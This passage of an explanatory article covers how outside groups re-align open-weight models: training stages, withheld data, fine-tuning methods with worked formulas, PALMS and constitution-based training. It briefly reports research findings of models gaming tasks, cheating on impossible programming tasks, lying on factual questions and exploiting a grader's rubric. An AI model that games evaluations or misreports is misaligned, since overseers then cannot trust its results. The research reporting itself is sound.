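# Re-aligning open-weight models whose training data is unpublished

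## What is released, what is withheld, and what outsiders can train

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. A developer sets them by training the model on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data. An outside group that dislikes how such a model answers moral questions can train it further to change the values it expresses, which is called re-alignment. But the group cannot look up which training data the original answers came from.

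### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build a model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Ai2 repeated this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. This stage supplies most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence about six of its own models.

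Pretraining also supplies moral distinctions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven models, each before and after assistant training. They recorded the models' internal activity on short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then checked whether the patterns separated Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral theme. They found that this structure emerges in pretraining and that later training changes parts of it. The result concerns which distinctions a model represents, and a model can distinguish an appeal to loyalty from an appeal to fairness without favoring either.

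Midtraining continues next-token training on a smaller and better-chosen data mixture. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. Ai2 trained on 100 billion tokens in this stage, targeting code, mathematics and question answering. The K2-Horizon team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for its largest model and extended the model's context window from 32,000 tokens to 512,000 during the stage.

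These two stages produce the base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. But a current base model may already have been trained on many assistant-like exchanges. Ai2 deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining of Olmo 3, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists instruction data in the mixture for its predecessor, Olmo 2. The K2-Horizon team added transcripts of AI agents at work, already in the model's chat format.

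Post-training produces the instruction-tuned model, also called the instruct or chat model, which answers questions and follows requests. It usually combines three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimization, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 procedure up to the reinforcement learning stage, using 2.1 million example answers and then 150,000 preference pairs.

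The order of post-training stages varies. Ai2 runs SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team starts with reinforcement learning, trains five separate specialists, merges their weights into one model and finishes with SFT.

Post-training takes less time than the training before it. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining, midtraining and a brief extension to longer texts took about 47 of those days. Post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

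### What developers keep back

Each stage has its own inputs, and a developer can withhold any of them. The table compares what developers usually withhold with the datasets Ai2 published for the instruct version of Olmo 3.

| Stage | What it adds | What the developer usually keeps back | Published for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowledge, general command of language | The corpus, and the filters that decided what stayed in it | Dolma 3 Mix |
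| Midtraining | Code, mathematics, reasoning, early exposure to instructions | The mixture: its sources and their proportions | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The form and manner of an assistant's answers | The example answers | Dolci Instruct SFT |
| Preference optimization | A lean toward one kind of answer over another | The preference pairs, and the rubrics for grading them | Dolci Instruct DPO |
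| Reinforcement learning | Success on tasks that a program or model can score | The tasks and the scoring rules | Dolci Instruct RL |

The last three rows hold the most direct evidence about values. Example answers show which positions the developer demonstrated, and a rubric would specify what counted as a better answer. The corpus and its filters affect values less directly, by determining which moral arguments appeared in the training data and how often.

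In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases on what they disclose about pretraining, using 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford checklist. The 27 releases they classed as open weights met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 they classed as open source met 16.07. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this difference comes from how they grouped the models, since the availability of data and code was one of the things that decided the group. Of the open-weights releases, 23 gave the size of the corpus, but none broke it down by subject domain, gave enough information to replicate the data, or included the training code.

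Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in the same model family and found that disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and each one's share, but its later reports give broader categories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points to 3.

DeepSeek's current series, for example, has open weights but unpublished training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) announces two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, and anyone can download both. Its summary describes the pretraining text as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality tokens." It also outlines the post-training, in which DeepSeek used SFT and then reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and trained a single model to imitate them all. This outline shows outsiders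 which methods the developer used, but it does not include the example answers or the criteria that the scoring models applied.

A published data mixture can be almost as hard to use as an unpublished one if its description is too vague to rebuild it from. For example, the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Zamba-v1 was midtrained on 60% pretraining data and 40% "high-quality datasets."

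A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. K2-Horizon is a large recent example, with up to 375 billion parameters. The team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from different points in training) and the code for each step. For midtraining and post-training, however, the team published only the pipelines that generate the data, so an outsider has to run them again and will presumably get similar but not identical text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss model, goes further on the material closest to values, because both the example answers and the preference pairs can be downloaded. The chipmaker AMD published its data mixtures and a checkpoint from every major stage, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

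### One moral question, two models

A base model treats a question such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as text to continue. It may produce an answer, but it may just as well produce another similar question or the opening of an opinion column, since such sentences appear in all these contexts on the web. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) added the word "Response:" after each question to steer base models toward answering. In the paper's opening example, the base model's response to the immigration question is neutral, and the same model after post-training responds in support of immigration.

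The direction of such a shift depends on the example answers. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on each of two widely used datasets. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the average probability of a neutral response on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral response hardly changed and that of a supportive response rose by 0.15. Both datasets were compiled mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so an instruction-tuned model can acquire a position on immigration that nobody decided to give it.

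Post-training also changes how a model answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common pattern in chat models' responses to classic dilemmas. The model identifies the dilemma, names the relevant philosophical traditions, and adds a disclaimer that reasonable people disagree and that it has no personal preferences. It then often picks an option and defends it when challenged, though some models stop at the disclaimer. In the experiments for *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the researchers occasionally had to send ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet a second message asking them to choose from the available options.

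*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company tend to give similar weight to care, loyalty and the other moral foundations. Its author considers post-training a plausible cause but does not claim to have shown it, and the sample of questions and responses was small.

### What counts as an ethical stance

A single answer is poor evidence of a model's values, because small changes of wording can reverse it. The trolley problem asks whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley away from several people and toward one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on four wordings of the problem. With the original wording, the model answered yes 14% of the time, and in most other cases it refused or gave no clear answer. With two of the other wordings, it answered yes 99% and 100% of the time. Oh and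 Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that responses were highly sensitive even to changes as slight as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)." Most of the models in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was phrased, so rephrasing it flipped their advice. That study compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the bias probably comes from the fine-tuning.

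The remedy is to average. An ethical stance is the position that a model takes, averaged over many prompts, on questions that call for a moral judgment. Bhatia and colleagues give a version of this that researchers can compute. For a topic *T*, such as immigration, they collect a set of prompts *X*, draw several responses *y* to each prompt *x* from the model *θ*, and estimate the probability *p* that each response supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it. The average of these probabilities is what they call the model's value on the topic:

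$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big], \quad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

Here π stands for the model's probability distribution over responses. A result of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would describe a model that mostly supports immigration, sometimes stays neutral and seldom opposes it. Bhatia and colleagues used 550 prompts on 11 topics, with five responses to each prompt, and had GPT-4o classify each response. Two of them checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

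This definition covers only the model's output, so a group that retrains a model can measure success without settling whether the model holds beliefs. But the result depends on the choice of prompts and on the judge.

### What is in reach for outsiders

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a small job costs very little. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* describes how Stanford staff trained an 8-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba to sort Reddit posts by forum, using 98,000 examples. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Accuracy rose from 41% to 78%, for under $5. Sorting posts is a much narrower task than changing how a model answers moral questions, so the price shows only that the entry cost is low.

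Outsiders cannot redo an earlier stage of training without the original corpus. To find out how a model would have turned out without certain documents, or with a different filter, they would have to change that corpus and train again. They can run further next-token training on documents of their own choosing, which resembles midtraining, but this too is added on top of everything the developer already did. Some developers also withhold the base model, as Alibaba did for its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and outsiders then have to start from the finished assistant.

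A fully open release gives outsiders the training data, but they still have to pay for training, though the intermediate checkpoints let them resume it partway through. Other developers can also reuse the published data. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents a "sovereign" model for which 46% of the midtraining mixture came from example answers that Ai2 had released for Olmo 3.

Outsiders retrain models for different reasons. Companies want a model that fits their products and their customers' expectations. Nonprofits and university groups may want one that gives more weight to a cause or a moral theory, and hobbyists retrain models to their own taste. A religious body may want answers consistent with its teaching, and a national project may want answers that reflect its country's laws and customs. National groups have a particular reason to care now because China has embraced open-weight models, as CBS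 News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026). A group elsewhere may therefore find that a convenient model to start from reflects values that a foreign developer chose.

There are three competing views on how outsiders should re-align an open-weight model. The first is that a short fine-tune of the released model is enough to give it a new ethical stance. The second is that outsiders should teach values to the base model before training it as an assistant, so that the values hold more firmly and extend to situations the training never covered. The third is that outsiders need the original training data, because without it they can neither see nor undo what the developer's training put into the model.

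## How an ethical stance becomes training data and a fine-tuned model

To re-align a model, a group has to turn a moral position into examples that a training program can use. It writes the position down as principles and collects prompts where those principles affect the answer. People or another model then answer the prompts in line with the principles. The group throws out the bad answers, trains the model on the rest, tests it, and fixes whatever failed.

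For example, suppose a woman's father has early dementia and still drives. She promised him she would not tell his doctor, and she asks a model whether to keep the promise. A group might want the model to give other road users as much weight as the family, and to say which option it favors.

### Principles, prompts and answers

Developers often call a written set of principles a constitution. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, so that a model could take them on as a role. For the driving question, one statement might be "I count the safety of people outside the conversation as much as the wishes of the person asking." "I am caring" would be too vague, because a caring daughter might keep the promise or break it.

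A longer constitution is not necessarily better. *C3AI* (2025) cut a set of 58 principles to 15 and still got strong results on safety benchmarks, with no loss in reasoning and mathematics. The trained models followed some principles well and others poorly, so a group should test each principle separately.

The prompts have to be ones whose answers depend on the principles. A question about how to boil an egg has the same answer under any stance, so it teaches the model nothing about values. Maiya and colleagues wrote several relevant prompts by hand for each statement and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, produce many more like them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write questions to which one of their five rules applied, and mixed in mathematics and programming problems. These ordinary tasks presumably help a model keep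 its other skills and stop it from moralizing when nobody asked.

People can write the answers used as training data, but this is slow and expensive. In *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models built for the information company Thomson Reuters, experts questioned a model on a wide range of subjects, including disputed political and historical ones. They then corrected or rewrote its answers to fit a constitution.

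A teacher model is much cheaper. Maiya and colleagues gave each constitution to GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese open-weight model, and told it to answer in character. But a teacher may also pass on its own positions on matters the constitution does not cover.

A model can also generate its own training data. Khursheed and colleagues put their constitution in the instructions to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and collected its answers to a set of questions. They then trained the same model on those questions and answers without the constitution, so that it would learn to answer as if the constitution were still there. This technique, called context distillation, depends on the model being able to follow the constitution when it is included in the prompt.

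Filtering removes answers that don't reflect the stance. Khursheed and colleagues kept an example only if both the answer and the reasoning before it fit the constitution. Chen and colleagues used a judge model to discard machine-written answers that were outdated, vague or refused the question. In the driving example, a filter should discard an answer that only tells the woman to consult a professional. But if every draft recommends keeping the promise, filtering leaves nothing to train on, and someone has to write a better answer.

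### PALMS, an early model of the procedure

OpenAI tried this procedure in 2021 with only 80 example answers. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories and wrote a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They based their positions largely on US law and international human rights law, and acknowledged that these reflected one cultural perspective.

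For OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), researchers wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly at first. A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, but they were poor and so was the trained model's output. The final dataset was about 120 kilobytes.

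Solaiman and Dennison used it to fine-tune base versions of GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model trained on the examples twice. The largest used four examples for each update of its weights, for a total of only 40 updates.

Training on well-written text might improve a model's answers whatever position the text takes. To check this, the researchers trained control models on 100 passages from books and news or encyclopedia articles, not selected for any stance. On an automated measure of toxicity, the control models scored better than the original models but worse than the models trained on the 80 answers. So the effect depended on the positions in the answers, not just on good prose.

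For the main test, each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average ratings for the largest model.

| Category | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
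| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Ratings rose in every category, though by very little on terrorism, and larger models improved more than smaller ones. Each figure is based on only 15 answers. The largest model kept most of its abilities. Its score stayed within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 benchmarks, and the biggest change was between two and three points.

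Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the models had generalized to some extent. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the models drew on similar text from pretraining. If they are right, training on the 80 answers mostly made GPT-3 more likely to express a stance it had already learned, and a stance that rarely appears in the pretraining data might need many more examples.

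Some of the answers were also bad in ways the averages don't show. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the trained model said no, but added that soldiers who kill civilians are sometimes justified, which the researchers had not intended. In a separate word-association test, its most common description of Muslims became "heterosexual."

The researchers chose 80 examples after small trial runs in which punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question stopped improving at around 60. None of those measures shows whether an answer fits a stance, so 80 is not a tested minimum. OpenAI was also adjusting its own closed model, GPT-3, so PALMS is a precedent for the method but not for outsiders re-aligning someone else's model.

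### Supervised fine-tuning

PALMS used SFT, the simplest of the common training methods. For the driving question, the example answer might begin, "Tell the doctor, and tell your father first that you are going to. Other people on the road never agreed to the risk."

Training reduces a number called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

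Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the example answer, *D* is the dataset, and π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to each token *y<sub>t</sub>*, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Training therefore pushes the model to change most at the tokens in the example that it was least likely to write.

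Much of the example answer is ordinary English that the model already predicts well, and only some of the words express the stance. The formula treats those words the same as words that set the tone or formatting, so the model learns the length, manner and mistakes of the examples along with their values. This fits OpenAI's experience with the amateur answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only good example answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, started from answers written by hired labelers. These examples show the model what to say, but they don't directly show it which plausible alternatives to avoid.

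SFT can also damage what the model already does well. Chen and colleagues did not use a separate SFT stage because they found that SFT changes behavior aggressively and causes rapid forgetting, even with varied data. Khursheed and colleagues did use SFT, and their model scored about as well on science and instruction following after their full procedure as before it.

### Direct preference optimization

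A DPO example for the driving question would contain the prompt, the answer above as the chosen response, and a rejected response such as "You gave him your word, and his doctor has no claim on it."

The method starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning, which Zhu, Xie and colleagues, in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, write as follows:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

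The reward *r* measures how good an answer is. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from that copy, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, even when moving further would gain more reward.

For the model π\* that achieves this goal perfectly, the reward satisfies an equation:

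$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term *Z* depends on the prompt but not on the answer. DPO also assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer *y<sub>w</sub>* to answer *y<sub>l</sub>* is σ(*r<sub>w</sub>* − *r<sub>l</sub>*), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so *Z* cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

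$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +0.5 for the answer that recommends telling the doctor and −0.3 for the one that recommends keeping the promise. The model is now about 1.65 times as likely as the reference to give the first answer and 0.74 times as likely to give the second. With β at 0.1, the loss is

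$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[0.5-(-0.3)]\big)=-\log\sigma(0.08)\approx 0.654$$

The loss depends only on the gap of 0.8, so log-ratios of −0.2 and −1.0 would give the same loss, even though the model would have become less likely to give the chosen answer. A common countermeasure is to add an SFT term on the chosen answers. Maiya and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.1, and Chen and colleagues tried 0.9 and 1.0.

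DPO needs a pair of answers for every prompt and the reference model's probabilities for both. The pairs can take little work to produce. *Reflect* (2026) had a model revise its answers according to written principles, then used 1,364 pairs of original and revised answers for DPO and 1,664 revised answers alone for SFT.

A model can learn a value from a pair of answers only if the answers differ in that value. If the rejected answer in the driving example were instead "This is a personal decision, and there are good reasons on both sides," the two answers would differ in firmness as well as in whose safety counts. The model could then learn to give firmer advice on everything without learning to consider other road users.

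DPO also does not generate new answers during training, as *Large Language Models* notes. This saves computing time but means the pairs cannot correct mistakes the model starts making partway through.

The right value of β varies with the setup. Maiya and colleagues used 0.1, while *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used 0.5 to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues tried 5 and 10, and their final recipe used a version of DPO that divides the log-ratios by the length of each answer. This makes the log-ratios much smaller, which probably explains the larger values of β.

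### Group relative policy optimization

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, so its training data for the driving question contains only the prompt and a rubric. A judge model scores answers against the rubric, which might reward those that recommend an option and consider people outside the family.

The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge gives each a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average:

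$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*G* is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers to the driving question. The rewards in the table have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.274.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor, because your father could hurt himself or others | 0.9 | 1.46 |
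| Tell the doctor, because your father could hurt himself | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| There are good reasons on both sides | 0.3 | −0.73 |
| Keep the promise | 0.2 | −1.10 |

Training makes the two answers with positive advantages more likely and the other two less likely. In full, the method maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

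The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow range around 1 in a single round. The last term penalizes moving away from the reference model, as does the objective from which DPO is derived. Some recipes drop this penalty. *MAC* (2026), which used GRPO as a baseline in work on constitutions, sampled eight answers per prompt and set the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

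GRPO doesn't need example answers, but it needs a reliable scorer and enough computing power to generate many answers to every prompt. It can only reinforce what the model already produces. If all four answers recommended keeping the promise and each earned 0.2, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Running SFT first makes it more likely that at least one answer is worth reinforcing.

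Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem, because it magnifies small differences in reward. If the rewards were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the best answer would have an advantage of 1.41, almost as high as the best answer in the table. Trivial or random differences in the judge's scores can therefore affect training about as strongly as meaningful ones. The model may also learn to exploit the rubric, for example by adding a sentence about other road users to every answer, whether or not it is relevant.

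### LoRA

Each of these methods can update all of a model's weights or only a small added set. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the added set consists of two narrow matrices, whose product is added to a fixed weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub>:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*W*<sub>0</sub> is a *d* × *k* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r*, and *A* is *r* × *k*. *r* is called the rank, and α scales the addition. As Zhu and colleagues describe, *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as released.

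A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains 4,096 × 16 numbers in *B* and the same number in *A*, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in the original matrix. At rank 64, which Maiya and colleagues used, the share is about 3.1%.

Training only small added matrices saves memory because the training program doesn't have to track updates for the model's original weights, though the full model still has to be loaded. A group can store the trained matrices in a separate file, called an adapter, and remove the adapter to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The group can also merge the adapter into the model's weights.

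LoRA does not reduce the need for good data, and training a small number of values can change a model's behavior a great deal. If the rank is too low, the model may be unable to fit the examples, but there is no formula for choosing the rank. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* used rank 8, while *MAC* used 64. According to *Large Language Models*, QLoRA, a variant that saves more memory by compressing the fixed weights, had not been shown to match full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues updated all the weights when training their final models.

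### Training from written principles

In PALMS, a person wrote every answer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, has the model produce most of the training data from written principles, called a constitution. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer in light of a principle, and revises it. Training starts with SFT on the revised answers. The model then picks the answer in each pair that better follows the constitution, and its choices are used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

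*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the procedure on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. This approach can work poorly with small models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites Llama 3-8B as a case of model collapse, in which training on machine-written text degrades a model's output. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that in models with fewer than about 50 billion parameters, revision often makes answers less coherent even when they satisfy the constitution.

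That threshold does not necessarily limit which models outsiders can train. Open Character Training uses models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, though a larger teacher model wrote their first training answers. Khursheed and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b write its own answers with the constitution in its context, then filtered out the failures. Writing a new answer with the principles in context may be easier for a model than criticizing and revising an old one.

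Open Character Training starts from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Maiya and colleagues trained each model on 11 constitutions, including ones for a sarcastic persona, a loving persona, and one that puts the flourishing of humanity first. They began with direct preference optimization (DPO), using a teacher model's in-character answers as the chosen responses and the ordinary answers of the model being trained as the rejected ones.

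The trained model then wrote more material about itself. It produced 10,000 responses to ten prompts, one of which asked for a long biography covering its character, beliefs and values. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts was meant to teach details of the character that the constitution had left out.

The extra round of SFT after DPO made the character more consistent. In one test, the original model gave the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." A classifier predicted the intended persona from the second reply. Its score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained with DPO alone, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the extra round.

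Different starting models also ended up more alike. Maiya and colleagues offered each model pairs of traits from a list of about 150 and measured which ones it tended to adopt. The average rank correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

These results are only partly about ethics. The researchers say the training changes manner more than content. In their opening example, models with different personas all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in a different voice. Only three of the constitutions deal directly with values, and the main tests measured whether a trait showed in the model's answers, not which side the model took on a moral question. In some tests, GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it might have favored answers that resemble its own.

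Maiya and colleagues conclude that training reduced general ability only with a deliberately malevolent persona, though their figures are a little more mixed. With the flourishing constitution, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9, while its score on a commonsense test rose by more than ten points.

Khursheed and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about their constitution, then used SFT, and finished with 60 steps of GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The constitution had rules on harm, honesty and gaming evaluations. The researchers also included preferences for America and six particular cheeses, because the original model had neither preference and any change would be easy to see.

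The trained models almost always chose the American company and the listed cheese. The effects on the other rules were less consistent. The models gamed one set of written tasks less often than the original model did, but before any further training they cheated about as often as it did on a set of impossible programming tasks. They lied less on factual questions after training on the documents and SFT, but after GRPO they lied almost as much as the original. Two of the three versions of the constitution led to somewhat more harmful actions in a simulated workplace. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules still taught the models to break them.

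Giving this model a new preference was easy, but improving its honesty across different situations was much harder. A re-aligned model's answers to direct questions about its values may therefore be a poor guide to what it does in a long task.

Chen and colleagues applied the approach to much larger models, including one with 397 billion parameters. Their constitution draws on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access*. For what they call constitutional DPO, they used the experts' corrections as chosen answers and the original answers as rejected ones. They also added pairs in which three open models had rewritten an answer to fit the constitution.

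Both of their models gained roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale, while general ability stayed within a point of its starting level. This is the largest reported change among these recipes, but it cannot be attributed to DPO alone, because the researchers had first edited the models' weights directly. The scores come from their own benchmark, which uses five judge models and covers disputed geopolitical topics, so they do not show how the models would handle a family dilemma.

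### Testing and repeating

A group should test a re-aligned model on prompts left out of training, preferably with new dilemmas as well as new wordings. It also needs a comparison that separates the effect of the stance from the effect of the training text's style. PALMS used encyclopedia and book passages for this comparison. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses a closer match, training one set of adapters on texts about a constitution and another on texts in the same register that are not about it.

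The judge that scores the final model should differ from both the teacher and the judge that supplied rewards during training. Otherwise the final score may reflect the same quirks that training rewarded. People should also read at least a sample of the answers, since an average rating would not have revealed the remark about soldiers in PALMS.

When a test exposes a weakness, the group can change the principles, the prompts or the answers and train again. Solaiman and Dennison completed one such round. They used one set of questions to find weak categories and a separate set for the final ratings, so that any improvement would not just reflect training tailored to the test questions.

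In the driving example, the retrained model might recommend telling the doctor but also start advising people to break harmless promises. More examples like the driving one would make this worse. The group would instead need prompts in which keeping a promise puts nobody at risk, with answers that recommend keeping it.

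## The view that a short fine-tune is enough

People who hold this view think that a model acquires its knowledge, and its familiarity with different outlooks, during pretraining, and that post-training determines how the model uses them. They see the developer's choices as a late and fairly shallow addition, so an outside group can replace them with a little post-training of its own. Nous Research, a Texas lab that retrained one of Alibaba's models in 2026, stated the conclusion most boldly: "The values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away." Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* quotes the line from the lab's own account.

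The view holds only if the model can already produce the behavior the group wants and a modest set of examples is enough to bring it out reliably. PALMS gives both points some support, because fine-tuning on 80 answers moved GPT-3 toward OpenAI's positions on most of the eight topics. But GPT-3 had no earlier assistant training to overcome, while outsiders today often start with a model whose developer has already trained it to answer in a certain way.

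### From LIMA to R1 1776

The view draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). They suggested that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which format and style to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should turn a base model into a usable assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 questions and answers, most of them from web forums and how-to sites. Human raters judged the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. When the researchers added 30 sample conversations to the training data, the share of excellent replies in longer exchanges rose from 45% to 76%.

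The hypothesis concerns format and style, which may be easier to change than values. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with safety, and the model gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when a prompt's harmful purpose was implicit. Later projects have stretched the idea to cover which claims an assistant will make as well as how it writes.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, made an early attempt in February 2025. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 a month before, and R1 avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or answered with the official position. *Open-sourcing R1 1776*, Perplexity's account of the work, cites a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer left out the share price and restated Beijing's position on Taiwan.

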